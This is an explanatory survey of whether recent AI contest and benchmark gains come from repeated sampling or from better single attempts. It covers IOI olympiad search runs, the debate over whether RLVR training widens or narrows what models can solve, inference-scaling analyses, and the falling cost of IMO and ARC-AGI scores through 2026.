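Another reason, according to Ficek and colleagues, is that the larger model makes better use of the judge's feedback. Ultra-CC trailed Nano-CC after the first round but gained 158 points over the next four, compared with 108 for Nano-CC. It passed the gold threshold after three rounds, one round earlier than Nano-CC.

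The table is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the larger model gained more in the later rounds mainly because its first ten submissions had missed more of what it could already do. After the first round, Ultra-CC was 161 points below its own Score@200 and Nano-CC was 100 points below its own, and each then gained roughly the amount it was short. Size may not account for the whole difference either, since only Nano-CC had reinforcement learning on contest problems.

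"Multiplied by search" is also slightly misleading, because search did not multiply every model's score by the same factor. Going from one attempt to 200 added 142 points for the untrained small model, 170 for Nano-CC and 201 for Ultra-CC. This doubled the small model's score and raised the other two by about 60%. The pattern is clearer when gains are measured against the points each model still lacked after one attempt. The small model recovered 30% of them, Nano-CC 55% and Ultra-CC 68%.

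Ficek and colleagues also measured single attempts by the models behind the two earlier golds, which allows a comparison of the four systems. The totals for the first two assume 39 subtasks.

| System | One attempt | Programs written, all six problems | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCluster with gpt-oss-120b | 244 | 195,000 | 447 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 223 | up to 78,000 | 439 |
| GenCorrect with Nano-CC | 291 | 6,000 | 468 |
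| GenCorrect with Ultra-CC | 304 | 6,000 | 502 |

The first two models earned only a little over half of the points needed for gold with one attempt at each problem. A modest model can therefore reach a gold-medal score if the budget is large enough, as the amplification view predicts. But the models that did better on single attempts scored higher with a small fraction of the programs. Some of that reduction came from better procedure. Ficek and colleagues report that switching from separate subtasks to whole problems greatly reduced the number of programs needed.

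The quality view gets more direct support from GLM-5.2, an open model from 2026, which scored about 396 points with single attempts. GenCluster needed between 500 and 1,000 programs per subtask, and a tournament, to reach that level. GLM-5.2 came out after the 2025 olympiad and its training data may have included the problems, so the comparison somewhat favors it.

### The live run at the 2026 olympiad

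Ficek and colleagues ran a special version of Ultra-CC on the 2026 IOI problems during the contest, so it could not have been trained on them. The system had the same ten hours and submission limits as the contestants, and no internet access. It scored 535.40 points, compared with 498.27 for the best contestant and a gold medal cutoff of 361.12. The run was unofficial, and the IOI did not supervise it.

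To prepare for this contest, the team retrained the model on solutions by GLM-5.2, which raised its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems to 59.4% of the available points. They then compressed its weights to a less precise number format and changed how it generated text. This lowered the score to 52.8% but let each chip produce 3.7 times as many tokens per second. The team judged that the faster version would do better in a search with a fixed amount of time because it could make more attempts.

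The system generated 200 programs per problem in each of the first four rounds and 1,000 in the last, for a total of 1,800 per problem and 10,800 overall. It chose ten of the last 1,000 by running them on tests the model had written. If the programs averaged about 84,000 tokens, as the model's programs for the 2025 problems did before compression, the system wrote roughly 150 million tokens per problem, nearly three times what o3-preview used per ARC puzzle in its expensive run. The hardware peaked at 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. If all of them ran for the full ten hours, they used 7,600 chip-hours, but Ficek and colleagues give only the peak. They say the comparison was under equal time and submission limits, but not equal resources.

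The 800 extra programs per problem in the last round may not have helped much. After the contest, the team ran the standard version, with 1,000 programs per problem, five times on the same problems. It averaged 521.72 points, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8, and the live score falls inside that range. The lowest of the five runs would have finished just behind the best contestant. The gap of about 50 points between identical runs is also a reason not to read much into the one-point and eight-point margins of the earlier golds.

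Other developers have begun to use the procedure as a standard test. *InfiX-V1* (November 2026) also tests its model by generating 200 programs per problem in each round, for up to five rounds, on both the 2025 ICPC and the 2026 olympiad. A contest score listed among a new model's benchmark results may therefore come from as many as 1,000 attempts per problem.

### Whether the judge's feedback is outside help

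Loops like these depend on information from outside the model. Under the olympiad's rules, this information doesn't count as outside help, because students get the same subtask scores for their own 50 submissions. But a student writes one new program after seeing the scores for a submission, while GenCorrect writes 200 after every ten submissions.

The submission limit keeps access to the judge equal, and raising it can increase a score substantially, as it did for o1-ioi, which gained 149 points. Yang and colleagues' ICPC result allowed up to 1,000 submissions per problem, far more than a team of students could try in five hours, so access to the judge accounts for more of that result than of their olympiad score of 439.28.

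Outside a contest, the verdicts do count as help, so a score reached with them can overstate how well the same system would do on ordinary work, where it would have to rely on tests it wrote itself.

It is harder to tell how many points the feedback itself adds, because rounds two to five of GenCorrect also brought 800 more programs and 40 more submissions per problem. Those rounds supplied 23% of Nano-CC's final score and 31% of Ultra-CC's. Isolating the effect of feedback would require running the same five rounds without the scores in the prompts. The ICPC offers a partial comparison, because its judge reports only whether a program passed every test. There Nano-CC rose from 8.6 solved problems after the first round to 9.4, and Ultra-CC from 9.0 to 9.6, and both stopped improving after two or three rounds. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a pass or fail result gives the model less to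 work with than subtask scores do. Both models also had less room to improve, having solved about three quarters of the problems in the first round.

GenCluster reached gold without putting verdicts into its prompts, although it needed more than 30 times as many programs as GenCorrect. OpenAI's ICPC system relied on verdicts even less. On 11 of the 12 problems, it submitted a correct program before receiving any feedback from the judge on that problem.

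## The dispute over whether training improves the attempt or only the odds of finding it, 2025 and 2026

After contest training, the smaller model of Ficek and colleagues scored higher with one attempt at each 2025 olympiad problem than it had with 200 attempts before the training. The training may have taught the model solutions it could not have produced earlier, which would support the quality view. Or it may only have made the model much more likely to produce solutions it already found occasionally. In that case the training did some of the searching in advance, which is closer to the amplification view. Researchers have argued since April 2025 about which of the two the usual training of reasoning models does.

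### Selection during training

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model makes a group of attempts, often eight, at a problem with a known answer. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if not, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely and the others less likely. GRPO, the dominant version, weights each attempt by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

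RLVR therefore uses repeated sampling with a verifier during training rather than when answering, and it too depends on how often the model's attempts succeed. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, they get the same reward, and training on them does not improve the model. This happens 98% of the time for a problem that the model solves once in 500 attempts.

### The base model catches up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RLVR models with the base models they were trained from. The mathematics tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the programming and image tests used other Qwen models. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set with many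 physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model's score with 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher than the trained model's.

In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 2,000 competition problems and tested on 821 others as training progressed. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
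|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On new problems, the single-attempt success rate nearly tripled while coverage fell by five points. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained model's reasoning stays within what the base model can already produce, and that training only makes correct reasoning paths more likely to be sampled. Their lists of solved problems support this. The trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, and its base model solved all 19 of those plus four more. They also found that the base model assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems.

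Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, had a different effect from RLVR. A Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. The stronger model can supply solutions that the weaker one would never have sampled, which RLVR cannot do.

The word "bounds" is meaningful only for a limited number of attempts, since, as Yue and colleagues concede, even random typing would produce a correct solution after an astronomical number. Their argument rests on the base model succeeding within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is practical for a laboratory. Training also does not always reduce coverage. One of the six training algorithms they compared, Reinforce++, ended about half a point above the base model at 256 attempts on all three problem sets. That is too little to count as an expansion,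 but it suggests that the losses depend on how, and how long, a developer trains.

### Lucky answers and longer training

A base model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, and this happens more often as it makes more attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand. Of 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one sound solution. For AIME 2024, they removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning, then found sound solutions for five of the six hardest solved problems they could judge.

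Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, made the same check on a much larger scale. They counted an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were right, and had a small DeepSeek model judge the reasoning several times. The 32-billion-parameter base model caught up with its RLVR version when only the answer had to be right, but when the reasoning also had to be right, the RLVR version stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

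Under the stricter count, the trained model showed no improvement over the base model on Minerva and little on two easier sets, where the base model also soon found sound solutions. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, and the judge model can make mistakes, although the result held whether Wen and colleagues required one favourable verdict, a majority or all of them. The objection also hardly applies to programming, where a wrong method rarely passes every test, and where Yue and colleagues had also found the base model overtaking the trained one. But Wen and colleagues cite a programming result in which NVIDIA's AceReason model kept its lead over its base model up to 1,024 attempts.

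In another reply, NVIDIA researchers presented ProRL (May 2025), a method that continues reinforcement learning for much longer and on more kinds of task. They argued that earlier experiments had stopped before the model could explore, and reported new reasoning patterns in their model. Wen and colleagues note that the NVIDIA researchers also acknowledged some loss of coverage.

Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, independently tested the ProRL models. From nearly 54,000 candidate problems, they kept 181 that at least one small open model had failed in all 1,024 attempts. The ProRL models' base had failed 115 of these. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the two released versions solved 9 and 11 of those 115. Skywork-OR1, another RLVR model, whose training encouraged more varied attempts, solved 21 of the 99 problems that its own base had failed. Two distilled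 Qwen3 models solved 59% and 66% of the problems that their own bases had failed.

Even the small gains may be partly luck. A model that solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average has about a 60% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts in one batch, and about a 40% chance of solving the problem in a second batch of that size. The base model might therefore have solved some of the nine or eleven problems if it had been given another batch. Luck can hardly explain the distilled models' results, though Mayilvahanan and colleagues warn that the training setups differed too much for a direct comparison.

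### The tests of 2026

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, asked whether the overtaking was statistically sound. Each curve reuses the same attempts for every value of k, so separate error bars cannot show that two curves cross. Yang compared the models problem by problem and required clear evidence of both an early lead and a later deficit. Of nine public models tested under ordinary length limits, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on, only one showed a crossover by this standard, and none did after a correction for the number of comparisons. These results don't rule out harm from RLVR, because the tests were often too weak to detect losses of one or two points.

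The length limit also affected the result. Base models tend to ramble, and an answer that runs out of room counts as wrong. At 8,000 tokens one base model lost 31% of its attempts in this way and its trained version 12%, and the curves did not cross. At 32,000 tokens they did. With that longer limit and 1,060 competition problems from outside the training data, Yang found these differences between trained and base models, in percentage points:

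| Trained model | Lead with one attempt | Lead with 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason, 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 |

The two small models have statistically clear deficits, so even ProRL's long training did not keep its model ahead. Neither 7-billion-parameter model has a clear deficit.

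Yang also traced the losses to individual problems. The base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Most hard problems became easier, but the solve rate fell to zero on 2% to 3% of the problems that a base model had solved, and these accounted for the whole deficit at large k. The trained model kept giving the same wrong answer on these problems, usually even when Yang started it off with a long stretch of a correct solution.

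A few such problems matter a lot. For example, suppose a model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, which gives 92% coverage at 256 attempts. If training raises one rate to 7% and lowers the other to zero, the average success rate rises from 1% to 3.5%, but coverage falls to 50%.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, blame the loss of diversity on the choice of training problems. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will practically always solve it at least once in 256, so more training on that problem cannot add to coverage but can still narrow the range of solutions. On two hard problem sets, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised single-attempt accuracy from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered coverage from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed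 256 times became solvable during training, but a larger number of solvable problems became unsolvable.

They then trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, and coverage rose above the base model's on the harder sets. With no successes to copy, the model learned only to avoid its own wrong attempts, which left more probability for everything else. This is some evidence that RLVR can widen the range of problems a model can solve. However, their full method, built on the same idea, beat the base model's coverage by less than half a point on two of four sets, tied it on a third, and solved three more of the 30 problems on AIME 2025.

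The same experiments give a rough estimate of how much search ordinary RLVR replaces. The table compares the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt after GRPO training with the base model's coverage.

| Problem set | Base, 1 attempt | Base, 2 attempts | Base, 4 attempts | Trained, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 76.2 | 83.8 | 77.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 38.5 | 47.5 | 39.6 |
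| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 11.4 | 16.0 | 10.8 |

One attempt by the trained model did about as well as the better of two attempts by the base model. In practice the training is worth more than a second attempt, because nobody can always pick the better answer to a new problem. The gain is still much smaller than for the model of Ficek and colleagues, where contest training replaced 200 attempts. That model had learned from a stronger model's solutions as well as from reinforcement learning.

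Other work from 2026 tends to support Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a small model got right only after training, and finds that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. It attributes most of the gain from short training to better-formatted answers, and a modest part of the gain from longer training to better reasoning. On the theoretical side, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) holds that without external exploration, training mainly redistributes probability among solutions the model already had. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain in the success rate with one attempt lowers the success rate with many.

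The evidence seems to fit a weaker version of the original claim best. Ordinary RLVR mostly raises the frequency of solutions the model could already reach, and it adds a few new ones. Some models do lose coverage, but the loss is small and partly avoidable. How far this applies to the headline results is uncertain, because the models in these tests had at most 32 billion parameters and the leading companies do not publish coverage curves for their own models. The public evidence on those companies' models points against the claim, because OpenAI's o3 scored higher than o1-ioi would have with a perfect choice among 10,000 programs per problem. Coverage must therefore have grown between those two models, though OpenAI has not disclosed how much of the growth came from reinforcement learning.

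### Better answers or longer ones

Training can also raise single-attempt accuracy by making each attempt longer. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate the effect of longer reasoning from the effect of training itself. He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he took to be its base model. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote and drew a line through the points. He used the line to read off what the reasoning model would score if its answers were only as long as the base model's. He counted the difference between that score and the base model's score as the effect of training, and the rest of the reasoning model's gain as the effect of longer reasoning.

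| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest answers to the MATH problems used about 30 times as many tokens as the base model's. Epoch AI had earlier switched off the reasoning model's hidden thinking and attributed about half of the improvement to training and half to longer answers. Ord pointed out that the model still wrote about twice as much as its base in that mode, so longer answers accounted for some of the apparent training effect. In a second essay that month, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) concluded that the improvement at a fixed length was too small to drive AI progress.

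The figures come from one pair of models, both now old, and Ord wanted the analysis extended to other companies and to successive generations of reasoning models. A straight line also can't continue up to 100%, although he found that longer reasoning still had the larger share when he used curves.

A more basic difficulty is that the two effects depend on each other. The base model could not make good use of 30 times as many tokens until training taught it to, so without the training the extra length might not have added the 28 points. Ord acknowledges this, and assigns those points to inference because users pay for the extra tokens with every answer. That makes sense for a study of costs, but it undercounts what the model has learned, since keeping a long argument on track is itself a skill.

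Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different objection. A model uses more tokens on a ten-hour job than on a ten-minute one, just as a person needs more hours, and this does not mean it is working less efficiently. The essay proposes measuring the cost of computation as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came without a large rise in that fraction, but the essay's graphs use invented data. The objection does not apply to Ord's table, where both models answered the same questions, but it weakens the case for generalizing from that table to AI progress as a whole. Redwood Research makes an exception for the mathematics olympiad golds, where it thinks heavier use of computation was probably one of the key advances.

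Published scaling curves rarely settle such questions. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* observes that o1's scores rise by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute, and that small models' scores do much the same under plain repeated sampling. It guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but finds little evidence of this in OpenAI's data.

### When a longer attempt beats more attempts

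In theory, serial reasoning can be far more efficient than parallel sampling. Suppose a solution has two stages and a model gets each right 1% of the time. Independent attempts at the whole solution succeed once in 10,000. If the model can recognise a correct first stage and build on it, it needs about 100 tries at each stage, or 200 in all, but without that ability it loses the advantage.

In 2024, before reasoning models were common, Charlie Snell and colleagues compared sequential revision with independent answers, using a model they had trained to revise its answers. Sequential revision worked best on easy questions, while a mix of revision and independent answers worked better on hard ones. Gu and colleagues tested models without such training, and independent answers did better than revision. The choice of selector does not explain this advantage. When Gu and colleagues applied the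 same selection to the chains of revised answers, the gap at most narrowed, and with a perfect selector it remained or grew.

The chained attempts did worse than the independent ones because their answers were too alike. The average similarity of Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs was 0.88 for independent attempts and 0.96 for chained ones, where 1 means identical. Gu and colleagues also found attention patterns in one of the models that copied from its earlier answers, whether those were right or wrong. Their comparison matched the number of answers but not the number of tokens, and the chained answers involved much less thinking. It therefore provides little evidence about a single long line of reasoning of the kind Ord measured.

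One of their results resembles the pattern at issue in the dispute over RLVR. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had earlier answers in its prompt, a single attempt could be better than one made without them, but a large group of such attempts did worse than a large group made without them. As with training, the typical attempt improved and the attempts became less varied.

### How AlphaGo Zero turned search into skill

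AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017, is the clearest case of a network improving by learning from its own searches. It began with random play and learned only from games against itself. Before each move, its neural network guided a search through 1,600 simulated continuations, which usually found a better move than the network would have picked without searching. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the move found by the search and the winner of the game. The improved network guided the next round of searches, which found even better moves.

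David Silver and colleagues reported separate Elo ratings for AlphaGo Zero's neural network and the full program in *Nature* in 2017. The network alone, playing without lookahead, was rated 3,055, and the full program, which added search, was rated 5,185. Under the Elo formula, the network alone would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games. Yet training had made the network alone nearly as strong as the first AlphaGo, which was rated 3,144 and had needed search to defeat the European champion in 2015. Adding search to the new network still raised its rating by more than 2,000 points.

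This loop is weaker for language models. AlphaGo Zero's search improved on the network at every move, so the network could learn even from a lost game. RLVR usually selects among whole attempts that the model produced unaided, so it has no success to learn from when all of them fail. Yue and colleagues add that a language model has far more possible continuations than a Go player has moves. It can find rewards only because its earlier training on text steers it towards sensible attempts, but that training also keeps it from trying very different ones. AlphaProof, which searches step by step in Lean, is closer to AlphaGo Zero.

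Go also has a perfect verifier, because the rules determine the winner. Wen and colleagues stress that a right final answer is weaker evidence, since the reasoning behind it may be unsound. They prove that GRPO still favours sound reasoning on average if sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. In their own training run, however, the model learned to answer nearly all the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial share of its solutions were still flawed. The reward could not correct those flaws because it was already at its maximum.

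The effect of an imperfect verifier on the training loop depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. The verifier from the first section accepts 90% of right attempts and 5% of wrong ones. Suppose it is used to train a model that is right 1% of the time, and each round makes the model reproduce the mixture of attempts the verifier has just accepted. If the verifier's errors are random, so that every wrong attempt has an independent 5% chance of being accepted, the share of right attempts rises to 15% after one round, 77% after two and 98% after three.

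Consistent verifier errors have the opposite effect. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of right attempts, always accepts one particular mistake and rejects everything else, and that right attempts and that mistake each begin at 1%. After one round of training, 47% of the model's attempts are right. This falls to 26% after ten rounds and 11% after twenty, because the verifier accepts the mistake slightly more often than it accepts right attempts. Real training moves in smaller steps but drifts in the same direction. Using such a verifier only to select answers lets some wrong ones through, but using it for training teaches the model to produce the mistake it accepts. DeepSeek added its meta-verifier to guard against a related problem.

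Many tasks have no usable automatic check. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes RLVR as confined to checkable work such as mathematics and competitive programming, and proposes using expert demonstrations to teach models to reason instead. Like distillation, this gives the model solutions it did not have to find itself, but it requires someone who can already do the task.

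## The same scores for a small fraction of the price, 2026

In 2026, public models reached olympiad and ARC scores that had needed heavy search or undisclosed budgets a year or two earlier, and they did it for a few dollars or even a few cents. How far this supports the quality view depends on where the savings came from. The cost of solving a problem is a product:

cost per problem = number of attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token

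Cheaper chips, more efficient serving and thinner profit margins lower the price per token without making the model better at solving problems. If a model reaches the same score with fewer or shorter attempts, the attempts have improved.

### Olympiad proofs at two cents a problem

In MathArena's test on the 2025 olympiad problems, the best model, GPT-5, earned 16 of 42 points at a cost of $54. A year later Cline, which makes a coding agent, gave eight models the six problems of the 2026 olympiad. The models had no internet access, and each had to submit its strongest complete solution. The gold cutoff was 29 points.

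| Model | Problems with full marks | Points for other problems | Total | Listed price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 0 | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5 | 6 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 7 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3 | 9 | 30 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 9 | 30 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 3 | 9 | 30 | $1.07 |
| GLM 5.2 | 3 | 0 | 21 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1 | 9 | 16 | $0.23 |

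The top two scores would have placed among the best at the IMO, where a contestant with 39 points ranked ninth, according to IMO's *Team Score Distribution*. At the low end of the price range, DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about two cents per problem. In 2025, GPT-5 had generated 32 proofs per problem at 28 cents each.

However, Cline ran every model several times and kept the best score on each problem, a selection step that the table does not show. Some of the reruns made up for faults in Cline's software that had kept models from submitting properly. But keeping the best score also rewards lucky attempts. The totals therefore measure coverage with partial credit, like the Score@k of Ficek and colleagues, and the selection relied on the graders' scores. Cline doesn't say how many attempts each model had.

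This kind of selection can decide a medal. Suppose a model always solves three problems, and its proofs of the other three each earn one or four points with equal probability. A single run averages 28.5 points, just short of gold. Taking the best of three attempts on each problem raises the average to 31.9.

Similarly, DeepSeek V4 Flash got full marks on the same three problems as GLM 5.2 and reached the gold cutoff only because it earned nine points for incomplete proofs. One US contestant also solved only those three problems, earned five points on the rest, and won a silver medal with 26 points.

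Those nine points also depend on the graders, which were models too. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 marked the anonymous proofs against a rubric and reference solutions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements. Taking the highest of several marks rewards overly generous grading as well as good proofs. If each attempt has a 10% chance of getting an undeserved point, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five attempts will get one.

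The listed price covers only the best run. Counting the other attempts would hardly change the conclusion about cost, since even ten runs of DeepSeek V4 Flash would cost about $1.20. The other attempts matter more for interpreting the score, because a model that earns 30 points in one run is much better than one that needs the best of ten attempts at each problem to reach that score.

GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score is more secure, because Cline notes that other groups reproduced it with different settings, and it doesn't depend on partial credit. The listed price of its run is about a seventeenth of what GPT-5's run cost. The two contests had different problems, and human graders marked the 2025 proofs, but those differences are unlikely to explain a rise from 16 points to 42.

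### ARC puzzles for two cents

Comparisons over time are easier on ARC-AGI, where ARC Prize tests every model on the same hidden tasks and records the cost. The table starts with o3-preview's most expensive run, using ARC Prize's latest estimate of its price. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version from March 2025, with rules that combine several operations or give symbols a meaning.

| Date | System | Benchmark | Score | Cost per task |
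|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 90.5% | under $12 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | ARC-AGI-1 | 89.0% | $0.02 |
| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | ARC-AGI-2 | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 61.4% | $0.04 |

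The July 2026 results come from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. On ARC-AGI-1, the cost of scoring around 88% fell by a factor of roughly 200,000 in 19 months. On ARC-AGI-2, the cost per task barely changed during 2025 while the score rose from 3% to 38%. The cost then fell to less than a fiftieth of its December 2025 level, and the score kept rising.

Part of the saving may be specific to ARC. Both versions have public tasks that developers can train on. Training on them improves single attempts but may not help with other kinds of puzzle.

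Entries to the ARC Prize competition must run offline on limited hardware, so their scores are separate evidence of what small budgets can do. The 2025 winner scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, at $0.20 per task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 four teams passed 85% and the winner scored 91.25%.

These cheap systems still use some search. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that ran a compressed open model on four L4 chips for twelve hours. Independent agents in separate workspaces wrote programs for each puzzle and tested them against the examples, and a refiner then inspected their solutions and revised the answers. The method is familiar, but the budget was far below that of o3-preview. The entry's score of 87.22% on the public leaderboard was the best of several submissions. Frieder attributes the result to many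 complementary choices in design, training and inference rather than to any single one.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the cost of each move

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that have no instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Because every action counts towards the score, a model cannot try thousands of moves and keep the best ones.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the benchmark in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, the software that connects the model to the game. The standard harness passes along only the notes the model saves. The other, a provider adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. The costs are for the whole test.

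| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With o3-preview, a gain of 12 points had required 170 times as much computation. Here, higher effort lowered the total cost, because a model that did more reasoning before each move needed fewer moves. ARC Prize's headline score of 99.9% is the best of several effort settings. It published the scores for the other settings too, and they show that choosing the best one added little more than a point.

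The harness made a much bigger difference than the effort setting. OpenAI had found the same in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose ARC-AGI-3 score tripled when it could retain its reasoning and condense long histories (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. These gains came from letting the model build on its earlier work within one long attempt.

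GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It turned each game into a set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. This is evidence that it didn't succeed by trial and error in the games. It may still have searched extensively in its reasoning, because the score limits actions but not reasoning, and the bill of about $19,000 suggests it did a lot of reasoning.

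In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal adds that it used a provider adapter, and that the best offline entry in the competition scored 72.56%. Frieder's system reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard in nine hours with one graphics card. ARC-AGI-3 already seems to be following the pattern of the older versions, in which an expensive system got a high score first and cheaper systems followed closely.

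### Where the savings come from

The research group Epoch AI tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). The price of a given score fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. It fell 16- to 19-fold per year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, presents the full analysis, which covers the period since 2023.

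Prices fall fastest just after models first reach a score, at a rate of about 75-fold per year. Two years later, the rate is 4.7-fold per year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell from $0.30 per question in January 2025 to $0.0004 less than 18 months later. That is more than 80-fold per year, close to the initial rate and well above the average. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance. If so, part of the early fall in price comes from shrinking profit margins.

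Cheaper hardware explains only some of the fall. Roodman and Bye estimate that prices fell six times as fast as the price of computation. If they are comparing exponential rates, computation gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year (13 to the power of one sixth), and other causes account for the remaining factor of about 8.5.

That calculation probably underestimates hardware's contribution, because running a language model also depends on memory and on the links between chips. According to a November 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If that difference lowered costs proportionally, hardware would account for a factor of about 2.7 and the remaining causes for a factor of about five.

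The remainder includes better serving software, smaller models and lower margins as well as fewer tokens, so not all of it is evidence of better attempts. Estimates of the total also vary. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that prices at a fixed score fall five to ten times per year, and attributes this to economic forces, more efficient hardware and better algorithms. It also cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold per year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's essay, Nils Lehr objects that some of the fall may be a subsidy, because investors are covering AI companies' losses.

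The ARC-AGI-1 results allow a more direct estimate of how much of the fall in cost came from using fewer tokens. In its large run, o3-preview used 57 million tokens per task. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost two cents per task, so it used less than a hundredth as many tokens if they cost more than about 3.5 cents per million. At an assumed price of 20 cents per million, it would have used 100,000 tokens per task. The number of tokens would then have fallen 570-fold, and the price per token would have fallen 400-fold.

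Much of that second factor, though, comes from how wasteful the 1,024-sample run was. With six samples, o3-preview had already scored 75.7% using about 335,000 tokens per task. DeepSeek's model would have scored 13 points higher than that with roughly a third of the tokens. The attempts did improve, but by much less than the price fell.

Model size explains another part. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for each token, according to Cline, so each token takes relatively little computation. Getting the same score from less computation per token is technical progress too, even if the number of attempts stays the same.

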